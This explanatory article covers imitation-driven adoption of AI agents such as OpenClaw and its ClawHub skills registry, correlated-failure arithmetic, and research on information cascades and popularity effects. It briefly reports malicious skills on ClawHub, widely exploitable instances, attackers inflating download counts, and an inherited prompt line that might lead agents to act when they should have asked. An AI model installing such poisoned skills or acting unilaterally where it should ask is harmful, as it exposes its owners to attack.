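# Imitation-driven adoption of AI agents and the risk of correlated failures

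## How AI agents are chosen and why shared choices can fail together

An AI agent is a language model set up to complete tasks by using tools to take actions, such as browsing the web, running code or sending messages. Few people who adopt one can test it thoroughly first, so many go by what others already use. They pick the project with the most stars, the add-on with the most downloads, or a widely shared prompt. This habit is old and usually sensible, but it becomes a safety concern when the popular choice has a defect, because every agent that uses it has the same defect and one trigger can make them all fail.

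*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among six ways groups of agents fail. Agents built on similar models have the same weaknesses, so the same input makes them all fail. The paper's guidance covers agents inside a single organisation, where somebody controls the mix of agents. Nobody controls that mix across an economy of separate adopters (the people, firms or agents that decide what to use). In this wider sense, a monoculture is a population in which most members depend on the same system or component.

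### What an agent consists of

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus software scaffolding, such as tools, communication protocols and memory. Shared flaws are easier to trace when the agent is divided more finely, into the model, the agent software, the prompt, the skills and the outside services.

All five are easy to see in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own device and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. The user chooses which model to connect. The agent software is OpenClaw itself, which passes messages to the model, carries out the actions the model calls for and saves what should persist. The prompt is a set of text files that the software feeds to the model at the start of each session.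 AGENTS.md holds operating rules, USER.md the owner's preferences, MEMORY.md long-term memory, and SOUL.md the agent's personality and limits.

A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. Its core is a file called SKILL.md, written mostly in ordinary language, which the agent follows when deciding which tools to use and in what order. Outside services are everything the agent reaches over a network, including the model provider's servers and the owner's calendar.

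A defect in any of these parts is a shared flaw if many deployments have it. Two adopters can have one part in common and differ in another. For example, two OpenClaw users with models from rival companies still run the same agent software and may well have installed the same skills.

### How adopters choose the parts

The most visible guide to choosing agent software is the number of stars, or public bookmarks, it has on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source code. OpenClaw gained 25,000 stars in one day, according to the publisher O'Reilly, and within two months overtook React, a web-programming library that had taken over a decade to reach its total. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenClaw had 196,000 stars by 15 February, less than three months after its first commit. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports about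 388,000 stars by 26 August and 81,000 forks, which are separate copies of the code that include any flaws it had when copied.

Stars measure attention, however, which is only a loose guide to use. According to figures compiled in *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, OpenClaw had more than 3 million monthly users and more than 500,000 running instances in April 2026, connected to over 350 different models. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, had about a twelfth of OpenClaw's stars, but some 400 companies ran it in production, while OpenClaw had no Fortune 500 customers. Star counts also hardly ever go down. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here* at the end of August that public interest in OpenClaw had cooled substantially since its peak in March, but a newcomer could not tell this from the star count.

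Models come with benchmark scores and public leaderboards. A leaderboard of test results ranks models by how they performed, whereas a star count shows only that other people were interested.

ClawHub is OpenClaw's registry, a public catalogue from which users or agents install skills and other add-ons. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), which uses snapshots of the whole catalogue, reports that it grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 in June and 68,096 in mid-July. New listings peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that level by May. Nobody reads the whole catalogue, so the order of the list strongly influences which skills are chosen. According to OpenClaw's documentation, *ClawHub*, the registry tracks stars and downloads to improve ranking and visibility, so past choices affect what later visitors see. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Stack,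 a technology news site, in January that users take a high download count as a sign of safety and that the interface encouraged them to sort by popularity. Other people's choices, when taken as a sign of quality or safety, are called social proof. Social proof can mislead users badly here because attackers also publish on ClawHub. *ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 skills and found that 49 were likely malicious.

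Agents can also choose skills themselves. OpenClaw's search and install functions are text commands, so an agent with permission to run commands can find and install a calendar skill without its owner seeing the alternatives.

Downloads on ClawHub are concentrated, but less than talk of viral winners suggests. Xiong and Zhang counted 62.3 million downloads up to June. The top 1% of skills accounted for 21% of them and the top 10% for 47%, while the less popular half of the catalogue accounted for 19%. The top 1% consists of about 650 skills, averaging about 20,000 downloads each, compared with a median of 515 for all listings. These figures are reported downloads, and it is unknown how many of the skills are still in use.

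Prompts spread when people copy their text, which can happen at great scale. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and people installed it about 2.8 million times in its first twelve days. When a user asked Muse to compare its system files with OpenClaw's, it answered that the file names matched and that the central sentences of SOUL.md were almost word for word the same, according to 华尔街见闻's *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw*. A model's account of its own files is weak evidence, but Nat Friedman, who leads product at Meta's AI laboratory, did not dispute it. He replied that his team had built Muse from scratch, with OpenClaw as a strong inspiration, and that Steinberger had got these things exactly right.

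OpenClaw's template includes the advice to come back with answers, not questions. This is usually good advice, but if it ever led an agent to act when it should have asked, every product that inherited the line could make the same mistake.

Adopters mostly take on outside services as a side effect of other choices. For example, when they choose a model, they also choose its provider's data centres, usually without thinking of it as a choice.

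### From copying to joint failure

The worry about popular agents is really a chain of five claims:

1. Adopters copy. They engage in herding, which means choosing what others chose in place of what their own information favours.
2. Copying concentrates use on fewer agents, skills or prompts than independent choice would.
3. The popular choice carries a serious flaw that its popularity has not exposed.
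4. Something triggers the flaw in many deployments at about the same time.
5. The joint loss is worse than the same number of losses scattered over time.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone might agree that adopters copy each other freely and still think that heavily used software has fewer serious flaws, because more people find them and complain.

The simultaneous trigger is the easiest link to illustrate from OpenClaw's short history, and it did not require an attacker. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how many existing skills stopped working in batches after the developers restructured the core program with AI coding tools. The skills had different authors and did different things, but they all relied on an interface that had no versioned contract to keep it stable. Updates to the skills themselves can have the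 same effect, because a single OpenClaw command brings all of a user's installed skills up to date, though that command also delivers repairs.

However, instances of the same software do not always share the same vulnerabilities. *ASTELD* reports that more than 15,000 (about 3%) of the roughly 500,000 OpenClaw instances reachable from the internet in late March were exploitable through a few known flaws that let an outsider run code on the machine. Most of the others presumably had different versions or settings, but 15,000 is still a large number of machines to share the same flaws.

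### The arithmetic of correlated failure

If N deployments each fail in a given month with probability p, the expected number of failures is Np, whether or not the deployments have anything in common. Having something in common changes the spread around that average.

Write 1 for a deployment that fails and 0 for one that does not. Each such variable has variance p(1 − p). The variance of their sum is the sum of those N variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of deployments, of which there are N(N − 1). If any two deployments have correlation r, each covariance equals r·p(1 − p). Adding up gives

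Variance of the number failing = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

The factor (N − 1) is the important part, because it multiplies even a small correlation by the size of the whole population. With 1,000 deployments and a 1% chance of failure:

| Pairwise correlation r | Average number failing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

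At r = 0, fewer than one month in 500 has more than 20 failures. At r = 1, each month has a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance that all 1,000 deployments fail. Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than independent failures would. Systemic fragility is the tendency of a whole population of deployments to suffer large simultaneous losses.

A single popular component is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose 316 of the 1,000 deployments share a component that fails in all of them or in none, and the rest fail independently. About a tenth of all pairs then share the component, so the average correlation across pairs is almost exactly 0.1. In 99 months out of 100, about 7 deployments fail, which is fewer than the 10 expected if all of them failed independently. In the remaining month about 323 fail, so a long record without a mass failure is poor evidence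 that a monoculture is safe.

The average correlation rises with roughly the square of the share of instances that use a component, so the effect of a flaw depends heavily on which layer it is in. If each of the 20,000 downloads of a typical top-1% skill had gone to a different machine, the skill would be on about 4% of half a million instances. A flaw that hit every instance with the skill at once would raise the standard deviation in the example only from 3 to about 5, though the most downloaded skills could raise it more. By contrast, the agent software is on every instance by definition, and a leading model may be on a large fraction of them.

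Failing together does not by itself increase the average loss. If 1,000 failures do a hundred times the harm of 10, an adopter who cares only about expected harm should be indifferent between a 1% chance of 1,000 failures and 10 independent ones. The last claim in the chain therefore holds only if harm grows faster than the number of failures. Limited repair capacity is one reason it might. If engineers can restore 50 deployments a day, ten independent failures a month cause about 10 deployment-days of outage. A simultaneous failure of all 1,000 takes 20 days to clear and causes 10,500 deployment-days of outage. At a 1% probability, that averages 105 a month, about ten times as much for the same average failure rate. Customers who would normally switch to a competitor also can't, because the competitor is down too. However, engineers may be able to fix a common defect once for all deployments,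 in which case no repair queue forms.

### Why choices match

Deployments can end up alike without anyone copying anyone. At least three causes produce the same lopsided download chart.

Correlated failure can begin with copying, when an adopter sees what others chose and chooses it too. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, each person rationally ignores their own private information and follows earlier choices. The crowd then looks better informed than it is. If ten people test a skill and 9,990 others follow them, the counter shows 10,000 users even though only ten tested it.

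Compatibility benefits are different because the adopter actually gains from other people using the same agent. A skill written for OpenClaw's interfaces is useful to OpenClaw users, so a larger user base attracts more skills and more people who can answer questions. Someone who joins for that reason may know that a rival is better engineered.

Adopters can also make the same choice because they respond in the same way to the same information. For example, two firms that have never heard of each other might read the same benchmark table and buy the same model. This cause may be especially strong where agents do the choosing, because many copies of one model, given the same request and search results, are likely to pick the same skill even if the registry displays no popularity figures.

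Which remedies could work depends on why adopters choose the same agent. Hiding download counts would weaken copying, but it would not affect adopters who rely on the same benchmark table, and those who value compatibility would find user numbers elsewhere. Registry totals cannot separate these causes. To do that, researchers would have to vary what adopters can see of one another's choices while keeping the products the same.

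People disagree about what happens when users copy each other's choices. Some think copying produces arbitrary winners that stay on top through lock-in, where an option's lead attracts enough new users to preserve that lead. Others expect bad experiences to accumulate and drive users away, gradually returning popularity towards the ranking that independent choices would give. Still others accept the shared risk in exchange for a common standard, arguing that everyone can inspect, repair and build for an agent that everyone uses.

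## The view that copying can settle on a flawed product

Even careful adopters can settle on a flawed product by copying each other. In 1992, two independent economics papers showed that people who sensibly learn from each other's choices can all end up with the worse option, even when together they know enough to pick the better one.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Before anyone receives a tip, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person then gets a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first and picks A. The second person can infer that tip, which cancels their own tip for B and leaves only the original odds, so they also choose A. They would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person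 learns nothing from their choice and faces the same decision, as does everyone after, and all 100 people end up at A.

Everyone in the queue reasoned soundly, but the second person's choice hid a useful tip from everyone behind them. Banerjee calls this harm the "herd externality". If the second person had gone to B anyway, the third would have learned of a second tip for B and gone there, and so would everyone else.

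### A worked example with firms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a similar model that applies easily to firms and AI agents. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and firms decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. It sees what earlier firms decided, but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the firm tosses a coin.

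Firm 1 has only its own trial, so it adopts if the agent passes and rejects if it fails. Firm 2 can therefore read Firm 1's result from its decision. If Firm 2's trial agrees, it does the same as Firm 1. If not, the two results cancel and Firm 2 tosses the coin. Both firms adopt a good agent with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595, and similar sums give the other cases:

| First two decisions | If the agent is good | If the agent is bad |
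|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 59.5% | 19.5% |
| Both reject | 19.5% | 59.5% |
| One of each | 21% | 21% |

Suppose that both firms adopted and that the agent fails Firm 3's trial. Two adoptions are about three times as likely with a good agent as with a bad one (59.5% versus 19.5%), which puts the chance that the agent is good at 75%. The failed trial multiplies those odds by 3/7 and lowers the chance to 57%. Because this is still above 50%, Firm 3 adopts the agent despite the failed trial.

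Firm 3 would have adopted after either a pass or a fail, so Firm 4 learns nothing from its decision. Firm 4 starts from the same 75% and does the same, as does every later firm. This is an information cascade, and public belief that the agent is good stays at 75% however many firms adopt.

If the first two firms disagree, their choices cancel and Firm 3 is in the same position as Firm 1. But cascades start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten firms is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%. In the long run, the chance of a wrong cascade is 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7%. A bad agent therefore has about a one in four chance of being adopted by nearly every firm, and a good agent has the same chance of being rejected by nearly every firm.

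Three thousand firms that copy in this way are right about 75% of the time. Three firms that instead shared their trial results and followed the majority would be right 78% of the time, and eleven would be right 92% of the time.

Wrong cascades happen 6% of the time when trials are 90% accurate and 43% of the time when trials are 55% accurate. A quick trial of an agent may be closer to 55% accurate, especially for faults that appear only in unusual conditions. If no trial reveals a flaw, firms that chose independently would miss it too, but copying still matters because it puts everyone on the same product.

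The model also shows how copying could help the average firm while making the whole system more fragile. If 1,000 firms each relied on their own trial of a bad agent, about 300 would adopt it, and the number would rarely be far from that. If they copy each other, the average falls to about 250, but the number is nearly always close to zero or close to 1,000. Copying therefore makes each firm a little less likely to adopt the bad agent, but when one firm does, nearly all the others usually do too.

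### How little it takes to break a cascade

A run of 3,000 adoptions contains no more evidence than the first two, though it looks solid. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore argue that cascades are fragile. They prove that one public signal can break a cascade of any length, even if the signal is slightly weaker than a single person's private information.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a trial that the agent failed, and the trial is no more accurate than the firms' own. Public belief that the agent is good drops from 75% to 57%. If the agent also fails a firm's own trial, the firm puts the chance that the agent is good at 36% and rejects it, but a firm still adopts the agent if it passes. Firms' decisions again depend on their own trials, so later firms can learn from those decisions.

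This reopens the question without settling it. A single new adoption returns public belief to 75% and restarts the adoption cascade, while a rejection cascade starts only once rejections outnumber adoptions by two. Under these rules, after the published failure, firms end up rejecting a bad agent 62% of the time and go back to adopting it 38% of the time. They wrongly abandon a good agent 11% of the time.

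Repeated publication works much better. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasionally making people's signals public when each signal is 75% accurate. With no publication, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. But publishing a weak signal before anyone has chosen can backfire, because the first person may then ignore their own information, which leaves the second person less to learn from.

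They cite a study of 84 growers in a New Mexico village as a possible real case of a broken cascade. Hybrid maize yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. The example doesn't fit the basic model well, since eating the maize changed the villagers' minds and nobody in the model learns from using what they chose.

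In the model, each firm also decides only once, so a published failure protects firms that have yet to choose, but those already running the bad agent keep it. In reality they could switch, at a cost. An agent's lead is fragile only when firms copy others for information about which agent is good. If they choose an agent for its compatibility benefits, its lead gets harder to overturn as it grows.

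### What changes when the assumptions change

Copying's tendency to settle on a flawed product depends on firms seeing each other's choices but not the reasons for them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of this research, compares the basic model with one in which everyone also sees the private signals of those who chose earlier. Evidence then keeps accumulating, and people eventually settle on the right choice. They still all make the same choice, so sharing results would correct the error but leave firms concentrated on one product.

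Agent registries are somewhere in between. Written reviews and bug reports give reasons, but a download counter gives less information than the model assumes. A firm in the model can use the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections, but a counter omits the rejections. A visitor who sees 10,000 downloads can't tell whether 5,000 or 500,000 people looked at the skill and decided against it.

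The basic model also allows only a yes or a no. Firm 3 makes the same decision whether it is 57% confident after a failed trial or 88% confident after a pass, so other firms can't infer the trial result from its decision. If firms scaled their deployments to their confidence, others could infer the result from the size of the order. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) cite a result by the economist In Ho Lee that, with a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the correct one. Firms do make graded choices, for example by starting with a pilot in one department, but a public counter may record a pilot and a company-wide rollout as one download each.

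The outcome can be worse if firms choose when to decide instead of following a fixed order. Each firm then has a reason to let others go first and learn from them. The firm with the best information loses most by waiting, so it plausibly moves first. If its trial is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, Firm 2 copies it whatever its own trial shows, and the whole cascade depends on one trial. Later firms would be better off if the leader's trial were slightly less accurate than theirs, because Firm 2 would then use its own result. A well-known company that adopts an agent early may have this effect on its industry.

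The model also assumes that trials are free. A firm that has seen two adoptions will adopt regardless of what its own trial shows, so if the trial costs anything, it has no reason to run one. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that costly private information encourages cascades. If firms skip their trials, the information never exists, and sharing every firm's records would not recover it.

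The most important objection is that strong private evidence can break a wrong herd. Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed that a wrong herd cannot last forever if there is no upper limit on how convincing a private signal can be. Eventually someone receives a signal strong enough to outweigh all the earlier choices, and acting on it alerts everyone who chooses later. In the worked example, a trial only has to be more than about 75% accurate for a firm to reject the agent after a failure, despite the cascade. A security team that reads the agent's code line by line could easily reach that accuracy. But strong evidence may be rare, and many firms may adopt the agent before it appears.

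This escape also requires adopters to know roughly how good other people's information is. *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity*, a paper in the *American Economic Review*, drops that assumption. The people in its model are unsure how others' signals work and judge each option by its worst case. With enough of this uncertainty, cascades arise almost surely, whatever the statistical properties of the signals. This seems closer to the situation in a registry, where a user has no idea whether earlier users tested a skill for a week or not at all.

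The risk also depends on the assumption that a firm with balanced evidence flips a coin. If it always trusted its own trial instead, two adoptions would mean two passed trials, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 25% to 16%.

### What people do in the laboratory

Laboratory tests began with Anderson and Holt (1997). One of two urns was picked at random, and the participants didn't know which. Each privately saw the colour of one ball from it, then guessed the urn publicly, in turn. In the main design, the ball's colour indicated the right urn two-thirds of the time, and six people guessed in each round. In 64% of the 45 rounds that later researchers re-examined, a cascade formed and lasted to the sixth guess. However, participants whose ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

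Six guesses are too few to show whether a cascade lasts. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with students in sequences of 20 and 40 people, paying a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. The standard theory implies that nearly every sequence that long should settle into one permanent cascade. Only 8 of the 116 forty-person sequences did. In the others, cascades collapsed and formed again, often several times. When someone broke a cascade, the ball they had drawn contradicted it 84% of the time, so later players had good reason to take the break seriously.

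These collapses tended to improve accuracy. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in over 21% of cases, whereas a broken right cascade was followed by a wrong one in under 6%. This is the best laboratory evidence that herds correct themselves, but nearly four out of five broken wrong cascades re-formed around the same wrong answer.

How long cascades lasted also depended heavily on how accurate the balls were. With balls that were right five times in nine, none of the 56 forty-person sequences held a single cascade to the end. With two-thirds accuracy, 8 of 60 did. Goeree and colleagues mention in a footnote one extra session with 75% accuracy and 20 people, in which 28 of 30 sequences did. That is only one session, but it suggests that cascades may be less fragile when adopters are better informed than they were in the main experiment. The trials in the worked example are 70%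 accurate, which falls between two-thirds, where cascades usually broke, and 75%, where they usually lasted.

Cascades break so often largely because people give their own evidence too much weight. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. A player maximising their winnings would do so at anything above even odds. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, reanalysed largely the same data, covering 30,683 decisions, using the signal accuracy players had been told instead of Weizsäcker's estimates from the results. The bias was smaller but remained, with players going against their own signal once the chance that it was wrong reached 61%, compared with 68% in the original analysis. When following others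 was the better choice, players did so 60% of the time and earned 87% of what they could have.

By either estimate, a typical participant in Firm 3's position would reject the agent, because the chance that its failed trial is misleading is only 57%. That figure is calculated as if participants with balanced evidence tossed a coin, but in the experiments by Goeree and colleagues, they followed their own ball 85% of the time. This makes two adoptions stronger evidence and raises the 57% to about 65%, which is between the two estimated thresholds. Real cascades therefore probably start later than the theory implies, and on better information. Giving extra weight to their own evidence costs individuals some money but gives later choosers something to learn from, the reverse of Banerjee's externality.

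It isn't clear that firms trust their own information as much as students did in the experiments with coloured balls. The 2021 survey cites experiments in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices over their own information. It also cites evidence that patients turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. Those patients had a great deal at stake, so high stakes alone may not stop people from copying.

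### When everyone asks the same AI

Adopters may also ask an AI model which agent to use, and thousands of them may ask the same model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice made people's choices more alike. This happened even though the AI tended to tell each person what they already believed, which by itself would make their choices diverge. Choices converged more in tasks where the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments, which suggests that people were partly responding to information.

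*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared adviser of this kind to the 1992 model. The paper is about AI labels that rate the truth of news stories, but the same mathematics applies to firms that ask one AI whether an agent is good. If the AI is more accurate than a firm's own trial, Firm 1 follows the AI whatever its trial shows, and so does every other firm, so no trial result affects the public record. Otherwise, early firms still act on their trials and can correct the AI.

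A less accurate AI can therefore lead firms to the right answer more often. If trials are 70% accurate, every firm follows an AI that is 75% accurate, and they are all wrong together 25% of the time. If the AI is only 65% accurate, firms overrule its wrong recommendations 62% of the time and its right ones 11% of the time, so they end up right about 79% of the time. These percentages are the same as for the published trial because in both cases the public evidence favors one answer by less than a single private trial would. Complete deference is better only if the AI is at least 84.5% accurate, which is the confidence that two agreeing trials would justify.

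Shared advice also makes a run of adoptions weaker evidence that an agent is good. Suppose ten firms adopt an agent because the same 75% accurate AI recommended it. Someone who mistook these adoptions for ten independent trials would put the odds that the agent is good at nearly 5,000 to 1. Knowing that they all came from one recommendation lowers the odds to 3 to 1, and they would stay there even if a thousand firms had followed it.

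Observers who suspect that other people's choices share a common source can partly offset the resulting errors. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026), a set of slides on work in progress, models a population in which some people use the same AI, others have independent information, and nobody can tell who is who. Reliance on the AI makes identical choices more common, so rational observers give those choices less weight and use their own information for longer. When the AI is less accurate than the independent signals and people with balanced evidence choose at random, a small share of AI users makes wrong cascades less likely than in the 1992 model, but a share above half makes them more likely. If people with balanced evidence instead follow their own signal, as most laboratory participants do, any share of AI users makes wrong cascades more likely.

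Wang finds that when an AI is already more accurate than the independent signals, improving it further can make a wrong cascade more likely. If the independent signals are 70% accurate and a tenth of people use the AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by three or four percentage points at certain levels of AI accuracy. The AI's accuracy must then rise by about another four or five points to offset the jump. Above 84.5% accuracy, society's error rate equals the AI's, however few people use it. Even a small group of users eventually reveals the AI's answer by going against the crowd, and that answer is strong enough evidence for everyone else to follow.

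All of this assumes that people know how accurate the AI is and act accordingly, and they don't seem to. Lu and colleagues checked their model against 480 sequences of judgments about news stories, with 11 people in each. The AI was right 75% of the time, while people's own impressions were barely better than chance, so a rational participant would have deferred to the AI completely. The average participant gave it about half the weight of their own impression, the same stubbornness seen in the urn experiments. About 20% of participants, however, belonged to a group that gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. The AI's verdict carried the same weight as 3.5 earlier participants' judgments when people saw it after forming an impression, and 6.1 when they saw it before.

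Giving different people different AI advisers would make them less dependent on a common source. In one simulation by Lu and colleagues, with a mixture of sceptical and trusting users, replacing one shared 85% accurate AI with separate AIs of the same accuracy raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99%. The simulation assumed that the separate AIs made independent errors, which is a strong assumption for models that may have learned from much the same data. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using a model in which AI systems learn from what people believe and feed the result back to them. In this model, replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one aspect of the world.

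## What music-market and download experiments found

In the urn experiments, people chose between two answers, one of which was right. A registry offers thousands of options with no established right answer, and each new user slightly changes the counts that later users see. Researchers have studied copying in similar settings, using pop songs, wedding businesses, software and Facebook apps. The song experiments give the clearest evidence that visible counts can change which option becomes most popular, while the evidence on software is more mixed.

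### Eight copies of one market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab for their paper *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On the site, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs and download any they liked for free. Most came from a website popular with American teenagers. The bands were so obscure that neither a student radio DJ nor a music editor recognised any of them.

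The site randomly assigned a fifth of its visitors to an "independent" world, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It split the rest evenly among eight "influence" worlds, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, so they work like eight reruns of one market's history. It is hard to know whether the winner in a real market was lucky, because a real market runs only once.

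Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice, with about 700 people in each influence world. In the first experiment, the site showed the songs in a three-column grid and shuffled their order for each visitor. In the second, it showed them in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the influence worlds.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the songs' success was within one world. If S is the number of songs and m_i is song i's share of all downloads, then

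G = Σ_i Σ_j |m_i − m_j| / (2S).

This is the average gap between two songs' shares, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets every download.

A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its share of downloads across all pairs of worlds, and the overall figure is the average across songs. If a song got 5% of downloads in one world and 1% in another, the difference for that pair is four percentage points. Two groups of people choosing alone would also differ a little by chance, so Salganik and colleagues measured that baseline by randomly splitting the independent group in half 1,000 times.

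They published the results as bar charts. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, give the figures:

| Layout | Gini, independent | Gini, influence | Unpredictability, independent | Unpredictability, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled grid | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Ranked column | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

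In both experiments, songs' shares were more unequal in all eight influence worlds than in the independent one. The average share was about 2.1%. In the ranked column, a song's share typically differed between two worlds by about 60% of that average, compared with about 20% between two groups choosing alone.

The download shares that Xiong and Zhang counted on ClawHub imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.48, which is close to the values in the ranked column. This similarity doesn't show that copying produced ClawHub's inequality, because some skills are older than others and some are useful to far more people.

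Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share in the independent world. Better songs did better on average in the influence worlds. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. Watts wrote in The New York Times Magazine in 2007 that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of 48 among independent listeners but came first in one influence world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in an influence world.

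This partly supports the view that copying produces arbitrary winners. Luck mattered a great deal among decent songs, but it did not turn the worst songs into hits. The stakes were also tiny. The median visitor played one song and downloaded none, so most people made little effort to compare. The comparison between the two layouts is less reliable than the comparisons within each experiment, because visitors weren't randomly assigned to a layout. The second experiment came later and recruited participants differently, and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%.

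### Turning the chart upside down

Early luck put different songs on top in different worlds. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false download counts could also change which songs came out on top, this time with 12,207 participants. They first let genuine download counts build up. They then left the counts alone in one world and inverted them in others, so that the most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. Later visitors saw the false counts and added their own downloads to them.

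For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run, so the inverted chart as a whole did not last. The inversion also made popularity match the songs' appeal less closely and led people to download fewer songs overall.

In the Music Lab experiments, popularity seemed to correct itself for the best songs but not for most of the others. How quickly a market recovers may depend on what customers already know. *Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos et al., 2016) reports a randomised test in a real video-on-demand market, where falsely promoted films soon returned to their true positions. Many customers had probably heard of the films, whereas nobody knew the Music Lab songs, which makes the songs a closer comparison for a newly published skill.

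### The count or the place on the page

Music Lab's ranked column showed visitors the download counts and also moved the popular songs to the top. Position matters by itself, since people in the independent group clicked more on songs near the top of the column even though the order was random, according to a reanalysis by Krumme and colleagues. The reanalysis also suggests that the counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they liked them. A registry that hid its download counts but still sorted by them would therefore leave much of the effect in place.

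Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) tested counts and position separately and with real money in *Songs of a Future Past*. They gave 1,107 people, nearly all university students, enough to buy two of ten songs. The songs were American hits from 1968 that hardly any participants knew. Some participants saw star ratings, some saw download counts, and some got an automated recommendation after their first purchase. A control group saw none of these.

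The ratings, counts and recommendations had essentially no effect on the songs' market shares, though people who saw them listened more. Position did have an effect. When another group got the songs as a scrolling list in order of popularity, with only the top three visible at first, the small inconvenience of scrolling made the market more unequal.

The participants spent almost 17 minutes on the task on average, plenty of time to compare ten songs. Antenore and colleagues conclude that people take shortcuts when comparing options is tedious, and that these shortcuts distort markets more than social influence does. By that reasoning, ClawHub's users are very likely to take shortcuts, since nobody can compare 68,000 skills. One weakness of the experiment is that the groups took part at different times, because the control group had to finish before the other groups could see its ratings and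 counts.

A field experiment on a wedding website found that both the count and the position mattered. Tucker and Zhang (2011), in *How Does Popularity Information Affect Choices?*, describe how the site changed its listings for two months in 2006:

- It sorted bridal shops by past clicks and displayed the number.
- It sorted caterers by past clicks but did not display the number.
- It left florists in alphabetical order, with no number.

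A bridal shop one standard deviation more popular than average gained about 31 clicks relative to florists, or about 9% of the clicks a typical bridal shop had received in the previous two months. Relative to caterers, whose listings were also sorted, the gain was only about 15 clicks. Roughly half of the effect therefore seems to have come from the better position and half from the displayed number, though the 15-click estimate is only weakly significant. An earlier paper about the same site, *Long Tail or Steep Tail?*, also found that the most popular vendors became more popular once customers could see past clicks.

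But Tucker and Zhang also found that the gains were larger for popular bridal shops in small towns. A small-town shop has fewer potential customers than a city shop, so if both have the same number of clicks, a bride can reasonably infer that the small-town shop is better. Among bridal shops one standard deviation above average, those in towns of under 50,000 people gained about 44 more clicks than those in larger places, measured against florists. The figure against caterers is similar.

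The same inference would apply to skills. For example, 5,000 downloads are more impressive for a skill that files Danish tax returns than for one that summarises email. Displayed counts might therefore spread users over more skills than sorting alone would. They might also make specialised skills attractive to attackers, who would need fewer fake downloads to make those skills look trustworthy.

The wedding site assigned the three treatments at random, but to whole categories. With only three categories, anything else that happened to bridal shops that summer could be mistaken for an effect of the display. Tucker and Zhang partly address this by comparing just the week before the change with the week after it. Small-town shops still had an advantage in that comparison, though the evidence for it was weaker. The study also measured only clicks, which don't commit a bride to anything.

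### Inflated counts for software

Hanson and Putler (1996), in *Hits and Misses*, picked programs at random on a commercial online service and inflated their download counts, roughly as an attacker would. Real users then downloaded those programs more than similar programs whose counts had not been changed.

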